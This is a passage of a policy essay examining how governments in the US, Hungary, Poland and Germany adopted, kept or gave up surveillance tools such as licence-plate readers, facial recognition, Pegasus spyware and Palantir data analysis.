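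Immigration seems to account for a small share of camera searches. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune published an analysis of about 615,000 searches of the Texas state police's cameras in a single month. Only 111, or about one in 5,500, gave a reason connected with immigration, while more than 58,000 concerned traffic infractions. Officers type the reasons themselves and can be vague about a search they know is controversial, so 111 is a minimum. The state police had told the paper that only agencies with signed agreements could search the network, and 206 Texas departments had one. But the analysis found that 3,075 agencies had searched it, and that 48% of the searches came from outside Texas.

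### Two waves of cancellations

Most of the early cancellations of Flock licence-plate reader contracts came from liberal places worried about Trump's deportation drive. Evanston and Oak Park in Illinois ended their contracts in the summer of 2025, after the state began investigating data sharing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract in December, and Edmonds, Washington, and Woodburn, Oregon, ended theirs in 2026 over federal access. Residents of many other towns raised the same worry, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

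The second wave was much larger and less partisan. The Institute for Justice's database (2026) lists 284 cancellations from the start of 2025 to 22 October 2026, more than two thirds of them from August 2026 or later. Many are in rural counties where the sheriff made the decision. The sheriff's office in Wythe County, Virginia, cited constitutional rights, and Bridgewater, a small town in the same state, cancelled after reporters revealed that agencies across the country had searched its data millions of times. By then, people on the right could also imagine themselves as targets. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) quotes law professor Catherine Crump, who mentioned reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. She also mentioned a Texas sheriff's office that had searched for a woman who had an abortion,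 which alarmed the left.

A *Washington Post* investigation in August found more than 50 officers who had faced accusations, charges or convictions over their use of plate readers, in some cases to follow former partners. An officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, had looked up a former partner more than 40 times. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in October that the company would drop a customer that knowingly broke the law but had never done so, according to Constantin (2026), in *Flock's CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*. Earlier in October, a judge ruled that one police search of the system was unconstitutional mass surveillance.

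Published totals of cancelled contracts vary widely. Common Dreams reported 82 since 2021 in an article covering the first five months of 2026. In late August, the campaign group DeFlock had about 100, including cities that had turned down a proposed contract. At about the same time, Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* listed 214 since 2021, including suspensions, some of which may be temporary. The Institute for Justice has the highest total, with a best figure of about 282 for October after removing duplicate entries for Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky. It counts readers from any company, though nearly all are Flock's, and leaves out cities that only paused their cameras or moved to another supplier. Its definition is the strictest of the four, but its total is the highest mainly because it is the most recent. The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock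 cameras* (2026) reported only "more than 100" in the same database in September.

### Tempe and Cave Creek

On 26 August 2026, two Arizona towns stopped using Flock's licence-plate readers within three hours of each other. Tempe, where about 63% of voters back Democrats, went first, followed by Cave Creek, which leans Republican. Tempe had audited its officers' searches every month and found no misuse, according to Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. The mayor, Corey Woods, agreed that the cameras had helped the police but thought the risk of misuse was too great. *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) reports that Tempe switched off all 33 cameras and decided against hiring another company.

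Thieves had stolen one of Cave Creek's cameras, and town officials cited misuse elsewhere in Arizona. They objected mainly that outside agencies could search its data, after which the town couldn't protect its residents' privacy. On the same day in Washington, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock, and Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill against the company.

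Tempe gave up a tool that worked, which the model of two rival parties would not predict. One reason is that the contract was small, at $80,000. Another is that the city feared police and federal agents elsewhere, who could already search its cameras, rather than the next council. Switching the cameras off protected residents from those searches immediately, whatever a later council might do.

Cancelling a contract protects residents only partly, because they still drive through other towns. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract in August, but other local governments' cameras remain inside the city. Each cancellation also makes the network a little less useful to the remaining customers. Richmond, Virginia, decided in October not to renew its contract, and its mayor said one reason was that the tool is "less useful" now that other governments have dropped it. If enough customers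 reason that way, cancellations will lead to more cancellations.

### What the police lose

Flock says its cameras helped with about a million police investigations in the past year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Police credit the network with helping to track the suspect in the December 2025 shooting that killed two students at Brown University. Austin let its Flock contract expire in June 2025. After a shooting spree across the city the following May, its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the cameras could have helped police find the three suspects sooner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

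These are good reasons to want the cameras, but the million is the company's own figure, and a search that "helped" may have been one of many steps in a case that detectives would have solved anyway. Results also differ from place to place. Salida, Colorado, cancelled for lack of results, and the sheriff's office in Bland County, Virginia, mentioned how few stolen cars the readers had recovered. A randomised trial in two neighbouring Virginia police forces, which Cynthia Lum and colleagues published in 2011, found that patrols with plate readers did not reduce crime in the places they visited. The trial tested whether patrols deter criminals, so it provides little evidence about detectives searching an archive after a murder, which is the use that police value most.

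### New customers and new suppliers

Flock says it is still growing. Around the start of September, a spokeswoman said that new city partnerships had outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, but the company gave no numbers behind the ratio. The Institute for Justice classes most of its cases as early terminations, and if Flock left those out, the ratio would be much too high. Langley gave a lower figure in August, seven new customers for each one lost, according to MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026). Both statements came before most of the cancellations in September and October. Even so, Flock works with more than 5,000 communities, so 282 departures would be roughly one in 18, and the network may well be larger now than when the cancellations began.

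Some cities dropped Flock but kept using licence-plate readers. Denver left the company in February 2026, after an outcry over immigration enforcement, and signed a one-year deal with Axon, which is best known for police body cameras. Langley said he was baffled, since Axon has contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called such a move "replacing one color of camera for another". That is slightly unfair to Denver, which wrote new rules on how long to keep records and when to share them with federal authorities. But a city's rules cover only its own data, and the city relies on the supplier's software to follow them. Other places also refused a replacement, including Englewood, a suburb of Denver, which cancelled its Flock contract in September and rejected a proposal to switch to Axon's cameras.

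### State limits

State governments have started to act too, and the most abrupt reversal came in Florida. From September 2025 the state's immigration enforcement board, made up of Governor Ron DeSantis and his cabinet, approved about $4.6 million for some 440 plate readers to help local police find migrants and smugglers. On 31 August 2026 Florida's transport department revoked the permits for readers on state roads and gave agencies 30 days to remove them. DeSantis now warned that the cameras could build a "dossier on your movements". FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis bans license plate readers on state roads* covers both the funding and the ban. The governor's office did not explain the change. DeSantis was governor throughout, but Floridians had changed their minds about whose movements the cameras were recording.

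Florida's order doesn't affect cameras on private property or automatically remove those on city and county roads, according to NOTUS's *Florida Becomes First State to Remove Flock Cameras From State Roads*.

Texas did less than Florida. Four days before Florida's order, Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending money on Flock. Dallas then decided to shut down 321 cameras that had depended on state grants, and El Paso decided to shut down all 150 of its cameras. The state police kept their network of at least 940 cameras and only paused its expansion. Much of the money for the cameras had come from a fund to fight the theft of catalytic converters, exhaust parts that thieves sell for their metal. The legislature paid for that work with a $1 insurance fee, which it passed without opposition. The bill's sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, told The Texas Tribune that nobody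 had mentioned cameras at the time. Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, Gina Hinojosa, wanted the state police to take the cameras down, but said that using them for border security would be "different".

Other states regulate sharing directly. Washington tightened its rules on plate data in 2026. Since July 2025, Virginia has required police to delete most plate records after 21 days and has restricted sharing outside the state. A 2015 law bars California police from giving plate data to federal and out-of-state agencies, but in October 2025 the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, which was sharing it anyway. A software setting can break rules like these without residents seeing it.

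New Hampshire instead requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a car they are looking for. Breached.company, a security news site, points out that this keeps stolen-car alerts but eliminates the history of everyone's movements. Detectives lose the ability to look back after a crime, which is a real drawback, but federal agents and sheriffs in other states can't search the deleted records either. The rule has been in force since 2016, under both Democratic and Republican governors.

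## What new governments did with inherited surveillance tools in Hungary and Poland

Governments that had used surveillance against their critics lost power in Poland in December 2023 and in Hungary in May 2026. Their successors had more reason than most to give up the surveillance tools they inherited. Poland's new prime minister, Donald Tusk, had been a target himself. Even so, the Polish parliament took more than two and a half years to pass a bill restricting secret surveillance. Hungary's new government let a Pride march go ahead, but parliament changed the law behind the ban only months later.

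### Hungary's law of March 2025

In 2021 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party passed a "child protection" law. According to *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026), it severely limited minors' access to books, films and exhibitions that dealt with anything other than heterosexual life. On 18 March 2025 parliament used the law as the basis for a ban on Pride marches, which passed by 136 votes to 27. Two smaller right-wing parties, Mi Hazánk and Jobbik, supported Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies.

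The 2025 law changed three older statutes. Police can now ban any gathering that displays what the 2021 law hides from minors, and anyone who attends a banned gathering commits a petty offence. Police can use facial recognition to identify attendees, because the law extended the technology to every petty offence. Until then they could use it only for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* gives jaywalking as an example of an offence now covered, and notes that parliament adopted the law in a single day.

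Hungarian police send a still image, for instance from a street camera, to the state forensic institute, whose software compares the face with photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences. Almost every adult has at least one of these documents, so the search can in principle identify almost any adult citizen, whereas London's live cameras check faces against a watchlist. The government therefore needed no new photographs when it extended the search from burglars to marchers.

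Police banned the Budapest Pride of 28 June 2025, but between 100,000 and 200,000 people came, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary new governement backs Budapest pride*. It was the largest anti-government demonstration since Fidesz took power in 2010. Police also banned the march in the southern city of Pécs that October. Participants risked fines of up to €500 and organisers up to a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

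Observers spotted facial recognition vans at both marches, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, a legal group that campaigned against the law. The vans' presence doesn't show that the police matched anyone's face. In July 2025 the police announced that they would not pursue people who had attended in Budapest, so there was no wave of fines from which to infer how much matching they had done.

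The size of the crowd probably mattered, because software can easily put names to 100,000 faces but each fine is still a separate case that the person can contest. Prosecutors concentrated on organisers, whom they could identify without software. In January 2026 they charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, who had co-hosted the march as a city event to try to avoid the ban. ECNL also reports criminal proceedings over the Pécs march. The threat of being identified may still have kept people at home, but the record turnout makes this effect hard to measure.

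### Live or retrospective under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police since February 2025. Police may use it in public places only to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Attending a banned march is not one of the listed crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, normally beforehand, and the country must have a law that allows it.

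Hungary would have to argue that it matches stored images, because the act classes retrospective identification as high-risk but does not forbid it. Police who search for a particular suspect need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are first identifying a possible suspect from facts linked to the offence. They may not search indiscriminately, with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person.

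The dispute is about how long police wait between taking a picture and running it through facial recognition. The AI Act's definition of live use includes "limited short delays", so that police can't escape the ban by pausing for a few minutes. ECNL and two other rights groups told the European Commission that using the technology on Hungarian protesters amounts to live identification and breaches Article 5 directly. That argument would be much weaker if the police pulled stills from a recording three weeks later. The groups would then have to argue that a petty offence, which Hungarian law doesn't class as a crime, is not a link to a "criminal offence", a decent but untested argument. The rules on retrospective use were also due to start only in August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

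More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. A year after the law passed, ECNL still described the use of facial recognition in Hungary as "unchallenged".

Other member states show how much depends on national authorities. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy switched on live facial recognition in the autumn of 2026, so the act hasn't kept a willing government from adopting it. In Austria, however, the data protection authority ruled against the police over a retrospective facial recognition search. The group that brought the complaint, epicenter.works, recounts in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person.

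### Hungary after Orbán

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026. The party had no seats in the parliament that banned Pride, and Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, had kept his distance from the 2025 march. He won with both conservative and liberal voters, and Fidesz would have welcomed an election about Pride.

Nine days after the vote, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the central paragraph of the 2021 law, which restricts what minors may see, violated EU law. The ruling undermined the legal basis of the Pride ban, which refers to that paragraph, but did not change the facial recognition rules.

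In May the new interior minister, Gábor Pósfai, said that Pride "must be made possible" but that changing the assembly law was not an immediate priority. The police accepted the organisers' notice for 27 June, and the march took place that day. A week and a half before the march, Amnesty International's Hungarian branch and five other groups had pointed out that every part of the 2025 law was still in force. They wanted parliament to repeal the ban and the penalties for attending, restore the old limits on facial recognition, and then hold a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify its use, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

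On 13 October parliament amended the 2021 law by 139 votes to 51, with Fidesz and Mi Hazánk opposed. Bayer reports that rights advocates welcomed the change but saw serious gaps. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had called the ongoing reform an important step but said more work remained.

It is unclear whether the October reform affects facial recognition, and the expansion of March 2025 appears to remain in force. If so, the police still have the power, but the purpose for which Fidesz created it is gone, because without a ban on Pride, marchers commit no offence and the police have no reason to identify them. The police could still use facial recognition to identify anyone who commits another petty offence, including attending any other demonstration that this government or a later one bans. The state also still holds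 all the document photographs. By the before-and-after test, the state may search for fewer kinds of people than in 2025, because the reform removed one group's offence, but the list of offences that justify a search is as long as it was at its peak.

A police decision not to act is also weak protection, because the interior minister can reverse it without a vote, much as American officials could remove the face recognition directive from their department's website. The marchers in Budapest in June 2026 were safe because the people in charge didn't want to fine them.

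On 1 December, Pósfai announced that the police would keep camera footage of their own actions for 60 days instead of 30, according to Bede (2026), in *30 helyett 60 napig őrzik meg a rendőrségi kamerák felvételeit*. He said that deletion had ruined the evidence in several cases. That is a good reason, and people who complain about police violence may benefit most. The change is unrelated to Pride, but facial recognition in Hungary starts from stored pictures, so unless other rules prevent it, the police would also have twice as long to identify people in a recording.

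### Pegasus in Poland

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone without the owner noticing. The operator can read messages, copy files and contacts, and switch on the microphone and camera. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought it in 2017, two years after the national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power. It used 25 million zlotys from a fund meant mainly for victims of crime.

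In April 2024 the new government's justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people: six in 2017, 100 in 2018, 140 in 2019, 161 in 2020, 162 in 2021 and nine in 2022. The targets included Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. State television published messages from his phone, and a court later ordered it to apologise. Tusk revealed in 2025 that the surveillance had also caught his own wife and daughter, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026).

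PiS says the spyware was necessary to fight crime, and that agencies used it only with court approval against people they had good reason to suspect. Many of those targeted may well have been real suspects. Prosecutors have given victim status to 44 people, about one in 13, though that number could grow because the investigation is still going on. Court approval was a weaker safeguard than PiS suggests, because Polish judges approved nearly every request for secret surveillance, and some said afterwards that nobody had told them the request involved Pegasus. Judges who thought they were authorising a phone tap couldn't weigh up whether to let the police copy years of someone's messages.

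Waldemar Żurek, who succeeded Bodnar as justice minister, suggests in Gazeta.pl's *Żurek ujawnia kulisy zakupu Pegasusa* that the government that bought Pegasus may have paid from the victims' fund to keep the purchase secret, and may have wanted compromising material on its own party colleagues as well as its opponents. Żurek is a political opponent of the people he accuses, so this needs proof. If he is right, some of those who backed the purchase misjudged the danger to themselves as badly as the American communists who applauded the Smith Act, and they were at risk while their own party was still in power.

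The Polish state did not fully control its Pegasus system. *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026), citing a partly declassified analysis by the domestic intelligence agency, reports that NSO controlled some of the infrastructure, including the server that infected the phones, and had the technical means to see what the Poles collected. Żurek confirmed this to parliament but did not say whether the company had ever looked at the data. The system had also never received the security accreditation that the agency considered mandatory.

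Poland no longer had the Pegasus spyware when Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023. In late 2021 Israel reportedly removed Poland and Hungary from the list of countries to which its companies could sell such tools, and the Polish licence ended. The coalition therefore never had to decide whether to give up Pegasus, but it did inherit the surveillance law under which PiS had used it.

### Prosecuting people before changing the law

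Poland's new majority set up a parliamentary inquiry in January 2024. Prokuratura Krajowa's *Informacja o stanie postępowań dotyczących stosowania systemu Pegasus* records that the prosecutor general appointed a special team that April to investigate how agencies had used Pegasus spyware. In September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges PiS majorities had chosen, ruled the inquiry unconstitutional, but the inquiry continued.

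The inquiry's final report, which parliament debated on 1 December 2026, names four men as politically responsible: the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, the former anti-corruption chiefs Mariusz Kamiński and Maciej Wąsik, and Bogdan Święczkowski. In July 2017, as a prosecutor, Święczkowski wrote a legal opinion that police could use surveillance software under certain conditions. He later became president of the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that rules on whether surveillance laws are constitutional, and was recently suspended in a separate dispute. The inquiry sent prosecutors eleven notifications of suspected crimes.

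By then, prosecutors had questioned 236 witnesses and had nine suspects in three cases. In June 2026 they charged a serving director at the anti-corruption bureau and brought further charges against two former officers, alleging that they exceeded their powers and falsified official statements, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026). Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026) reported on 3 December that charges were expected against Ziobro, Święczkowski and two former prosecutors, and that the head of the police under PiS had become a suspect.

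Ziobro fled to Hungary, where Orbán's government gave him asylum, and moved to the United States after Orbán's defeat. Poland has asked Washington to extradite him.

Criminal cases punish past use and may make the next officer hesitate before signing a false statement, but they don't change what the law allows. The law had been a problem long before Pegasus. In July 2014, when Tusk's party was previously in government, the Constitutional Tribunal struck down parts of the surveillance law and gave parliament 18 months to replace them. The party lost the 2015 election without replacing them, and PiS wrote the new provisions in early 2016.

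The European Court of Human Rights ruled on that version on 28 May 2024, in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland*. A lawyer and four activists had complained that they could be under surveillance without finding out. They couldn't prove that anyone had spied on them, but the court accepted their case because the law gave them no way to check. It found that the rules violated the right to private life in three ways. Judges did too little to control secret surveillance, phone companies had to store data on everybody's communications for the authorities, and the 2016 anti-terrorism law let the security service watch foreigners for up to three months without a judge's approval.

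A judgment from the European Court of Human Rights obliges a country to fix its law but doesn't suspend the law in the meantime. The court ruled against Hungary's rules on secret surveillance in 2016, and Orbán's government was still putting off the changes years later.

On 31 July 2026, more than two years after the Polish judgment, the lower house, the Sejm, passed a bill to strengthen judges' control over interception. It accepted most of the Senate's amendments on 4 September. According to *Sądy zyskają większą kontrolę nad podsłuchami służb* (Łozińska 2026), the prosecutor general will have to publish every year how many people the agencies had under surveillance, and the material will have to be destroyed by fixed deadlines. The bill covers interception, so it probably leaves the blanket storage of phone data unchanged.

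The bill's main author was Radosław Kujawa, deputy to the minister who coordinates the secret services. An official in that position knows how the agencies work and is unlikely to bind them too tightly. Critics on the right object that the bill trusts judges too much. Woyciechowski (2026), in *Lex Kujawa*, cites Tomasz Szmydt, a Polish judge who fled to Belarus in 2024. The concern is fair, since a disloyal judge who knows more about an operation can betray more. But judges who know too little can approve things they don't understand, as happened with Pegasus.

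The bill then went to President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backs. He had 21 days to sign it, veto it or send it to the Constitutional Tribunal. Overriding a veto takes three fifths of the Sejm, which Tusk's coalition doesn't have. Nawrocki has also used the veto to get laws rewritten. Winogrodzki (2026) reports in *Nawrocki podpisał pięć ustaw, jego rzecznik zwrócił uwagę na jedną* that he signed a law on online services in September after vetoing an earlier version, and that his spokesman called the new one better. It is unclear whether he signed the surveillance bill, so it can't yet be counted as a reform.

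### Secrets the new government keeps

Bodnar disclosed the total of 578 within four months of the change of government, but details have been harder to get. In April 2025 a Polish transparency group asked the justice ministry, the prosecutors and the anti-corruption bureau who had been targeted with Pegasus, how often, at what cost and with what consequences for the officials involved. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Kogo inwigilowano Pegasusem?* (2026) describes what happened next.

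The bureau refused. The ministry said most of the questions were for the prosecutors. But in Poland the justice minister is also the prosecutor general, so the ministry was referring the group to its own minister. A Warsaw court rejected the ministry's argument but held that the names of the targets were not public information. On 5 November 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court partly overturned this ruling and ordered the ministry to deal with the request. Courts have now issued five judgments on these requests, nearly all different, and the group has taken the prosecutors' refusal to Strasbourg.

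Some of this secrecy protects people, because a list of names would expose those the previous government had wronged, along with suspects in investigations that may have been legitimate. The need to protect them doesn't explain why the ministry was late in disclosing the cost.

Tusk's government also inherited the merged office of justice minister and prosecutor general. PiS combined the two posts in 2016, which gave Ziobro, a party politician, command over every prosecutor in the country. Tusk's camp criticised this in opposition, but almost three years into its own government one politician still holds both posts. Żurek therefore oversees the prosecutors pursuing the former PiS ministers, who call the cases political revenge. They would find that harder to argue if an independent prosecutor had brought the charges.

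### How former targets behaved in office

The model of repeal predicts that a new government gives up an inherited power only if it fears losing office and expects the repeal to last. Poland fits the first condition fairly well. Tusk's coalition passed no limits on surveillance in its first two years, when it had just won and its memory of Pegasus was freshest. It passed them in the summer of 2026, after its candidate lost the presidency to Nawrocki and with a parliamentary election due in 2027.

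A more ordinary explanation is that Andrzej Duda, another PiS ally, was president until August 2025 and might have vetoed a bill. But Nawrocki could veto one just as easily, and the coalition went ahead under him. Coalitions are also slow, and this one was dealing with courts, prosecutors and state media at the same time, so the timing is only suggestive.

The model doesn't account for the prosecutions, because it leaves out the possibility that a government keeps a power while punishing the individuals who abused it. A new government has little reason not to do this, since it loses no capability and its own voters approve. But prosecutions protect those voters less well than a change in the law would, because the next justice minister, who would automatically be prosecutor general too, can drop the cases on taking office.

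Fidesz aimed the 2025 law mainly at gay and transgender people and the liberal opposition that marched with them, rather than at Magyar's Tisza, which was building a broader and more cautious coalition. The possible loss, *c*, was therefore smaller for Tisza than Pegasus had made it for Tusk. Tisza had also just won by a landslide, so it had little fear of losing the next election. For both reasons, the model predicts that Tisza would keep the power it inherited, and it apparently has kept the power to use facial recognition.

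The 2021 law is the exception, and the model's other condition, that repeal should last, helps explain why. After the April ruling, any future government that restored the restrictions on what minors may see would be defying the EU's highest court and risking fines. That lowers *r*, the chance of restoration, for the 2021 law but not for the facial recognition rules, on which the court hasn't ruled. Parliament amended the 2021 law and seems to have left the facial recognition rules in place. Magyar also had other reasons to comply, such as wanting the EU money that Brussels had withheld from Orbán, so the ruling may have mattered more because of the money at stake than because it made the change harder to reverse.

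Tisza could pass a lasting limit on facial recognition without help from a court. Its 139 votes in October were 70% of the 199 seats, and two thirds is enough to amend the constitution or to pass a special kind of statute that only another two-thirds majority can change. Orbán used such statutes for years to constrain his successors. Tisza could use one to restrict facial recognition to serious crimes, and a later government with an ordinary majority couldn't undo it. The government is only seven months old and may still do this, but it can count on those votes only until the next election, due in 2030.

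## Police data analysis in Germany and the rise of the AfD

Fidesz and PiS built up surveillance powers and then lost office. In Germany, the parties that bought police data-analysis software mostly still govern, but the party many of them fear is catching up. On 8 December 2026 the candidate of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right anti-immigration party, came within one vote of becoming a state premier. No AfD member has held that office, which would give the party command of a police force.

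### What the software joins

A German police force typically keeps case files, records of wanted people, and the phone data from each large investigation in separate systems. An officer who wants everything on one name has to search each system and compare the results by hand. Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, searches them together and shows links between people, places and events, as heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir* explains.

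Suppose a gang blows up a cash machine and a witness remembers a grey Audi and half its number plate. The software finds that officers stopped a grey Audi with a matching plate two nights earlier, 30 kilometres away. It also finds the driver's phone number in the contacts of a phone that detectives seized in a drugs case last year. An analyst could find all this without the software, but it might take days, and the gang may strike again that weekend.

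The same search also brings up the Audi's passenger, who is not suspected of anything, and a woman who once reported a scrape with the car in a supermarket car park. Tobias Keber, Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, raised this problem in heise online's *Baden-Württemberg police may be allowed to use Palantir software temporarily*. Police files contain witnesses, people who phoned in a tip, and anyone whose number was in a confiscated phone. Supporters reply that the software uses only data the police have lawfully stored and nothing from the internet. That limit is important, but after decades of record-keeping, the police hold a great deal of data about people who did nothing wrong.

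### One coalition after another

Hesse was the first state to adopt the data analysis software, in 2017, under a coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU) and Greens, and it passed a law authorizing its use in 2018. The Social Democrats (SPD), then in opposition, pushed for a parliamentary inquiry into the purchase. The SPD replaced the Greens in the state government in January 2024, and Hesse's police still use the software.

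| State | Who introduced the software | Who has governed with it since |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | CDU and Greens | CDU and SPD |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | CDU and Free Democrats | CDU and Greens |
| Bavaria | Christian Social Union (CSU) and Free Voters | the same coalition |
| Baden-Württemberg | Greens and CDU (contract signed, not yet in use) | the same coalition, with a new premier |

A party's position on Palantir depends a good deal on whether it governs the state in question. The SPD wants Baden-Württemberg to cancel its Palantir contract, but in Hesse the party is part of a government that uses the same product. Christian Gehring, a CDU member of Baden-Württemberg's parliament, the Landtag, pointed this out in a July 2026 debate recorded in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Plenarprotokoll 18/10* (2026). He described an imaginary drive north through the states whose coalitions use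 Palantir and asked whether those coalitions were all mad.

The AfD has supported the power too, voting with the governing coalition for Bavaria's 2024 law, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police get new tools*.

### The judgment of 16 February 2023

The Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings test cases, organised constitutional complaints against the laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hamburg's law, passed under the SPD and Greens, was nearly identical to Hesse's, though its police had not started using data analysis software. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in each law that let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes before any identifiable danger existed. The ruling against Hamburg's provision took effect immediately. The court let Hesse keep using its provision under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023 to give it time to write a new one.

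The court started with the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use data about them. Automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data it uses, including the woman in the car park. Two factors determine how strong a justification the police need.

One intrusion comes from how the police got the data. Only a very grave threat can justify bugging a flat, so the recordings can't simply be used in a burglary inquiry. The second intrusion comes from the analysis itself. Joining harmless records can reveal something that none of them contains alone, and with enough records the result approaches a profile of a person's life. The court said that the severity of this second intrusion depends mainly on the type and amount of data and on the method. Searching traffic-stop records for one number plate is a minor intrusion compared with an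 open-ended search through all case files, using software that looks for patterns by itself or rates how dangerous people are.

If a law allows a serious intrusion, police may use the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state. They also need a sufficiently specific danger, meaning facts that already point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to the people likely to be involved. A legislature can drop the danger requirement only if it limits the data and methods so clearly and narrowly that the intrusion becomes much less serious.

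Lawmakers can therefore let the police search either nearly all the data in rare and grave situations or a small part of it in more ordinary ones. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed broad searches without requiring a specific danger. The court also let legislatures leave some details about data and methods to published administrative rules, as long as the statute itself settles the essentials. A new interior minister can rewrite those rules without a legislative vote.

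### What legislatures did next

The judgment did not forbid the software, and it set out fairly precisely what a valid law would have to contain. Hesse passed a new version in the summer of 2023. Bavaria legislated in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg and Berlin followed in late 2025. In 2026 the federal government, a coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD, drafted laws to give federal police forces a similar power. More police forces gained legal permission to use the software, though the court had narrowed what they may do with it.

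In Berlin the CDU and SPD passed the law, and the Greens and the Left, both then in opposition, challenged it. A month earlier the Greens in Baden-Württemberg had helped pass one. The two positions only partly conflict, because Berlin's law also covers other things, including secret entry into homes to install spyware on a suspect's devices. The Society for Civil Rights has also challenged the laws in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, so the court may have to decide whether legislatures followed its instructions closely enough.

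### Baden-Württemberg signs first

In 2025 the Greens led Baden-Württemberg's government under Winfried Kretschmann, and the CDU held the interior ministry. According to the Greens, the two parties had agreed the previous autumn that the police should be able to analyse data automatically. They had not agreed on a supplier. The ministry negotiated with Palantir from November 2024 and signed a five-year contract for about €25 million in March 2025.

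No law yet allowed the police to use what the ministry had bought. The state held no tender of its own because it joined a framework contract that Bavaria had awarded after a competition in 2021. The contract gave the state no right to terminate early. The ministry said a fixed-price offer was about to expire and waiting would have doubled the cost. Grüne Baden-Württemberg's *Für europäische Unabhängigkeit und digitale Souveränität* (2025) calls the contract a political mistake that the ministry made without the Greens' consent.

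The Greens could have refused to pass a law, but the state would have paid €25 million for software its police could not legally use, and the CDU would have blamed the Greens for the waste. In the model's terms, the ministry had raised *k*, the cost of giving the tool up, before its coalition partner had a say.

According to a report by the broadcaster SWR, the Greens would settle the dispute only if the coalition made progress on enlarging the Black Forest National Park. In late July 2025 the parties announced an agreement that covered both issues. The agenda in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *134. Sitzung* (2025) shows that parliament passed the two laws one directly after the other on 12 November 2025, which fits the report of a trade. Such a trade also fits the model, in which a faction weighs gains against losses, except that the Greens' gain was a larger national park.

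They also won limits on the software. On 29 July 2025 the cabinet decided not to renew the contract after five years and not to use Palantir's AI products, though a later cabinet can reverse both decisions. A parliamentary committee received new powers to oversee the police's use of the program. The contract will end in 2030, but the new section 47a of the police law doesn't depend on Palantir. The government plans to replace Palantir's program with a European product, and the police would go on searching the same files.

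### The Greens vote against their own government

On the day parliament passed the law, the Greens' state executive adopted a motion against using Palantir, to be put to a party conference in Ludwigsburg that December. The resolution calls on the state to stop using the software as soon as possible and let the contract run out. It also describes automated data analysis, under strict data protection, as an important tool of modern police work. The party objected to the company, whose co-founder Peter Thiel many Greens regard as an enemy of democracy, but accepted the police's power to analyze data this way.

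Cem Özdemir, the Greens' candidate to succeed Kretschmann, promised during the campaign to replace Palantir quickly. He became premier in 2026, again in coalition with the CDU, whose leader Manuel Hagel took over the interior ministry. The coalition agreement set 2030 as the deadline for a European alternative, the year the contract would have ended anyway.

In July 2026 the SPD moved that the state cancel the contract and never use the software. Pascal Haggenmüller, speaking for the Greens, said the question was no longer whether to analyse data but how. The motion failed on 23 July. A day later the Greens' ordinary members finished voting in a ballot that Palantir's critics in the party had forced. About 92% of the roughly 10,400 who took part wanted an immediate stop, according to European Cloud (2026), but the government carried on.

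The members had no way to enforce their vote. Their party led the government, but to end the contract it needed the CDU's agreement and would have had to pay for the unused years. A clause letting the state terminate with six months' notice would have given the vote some force, but nobody could have added one after March 2025.

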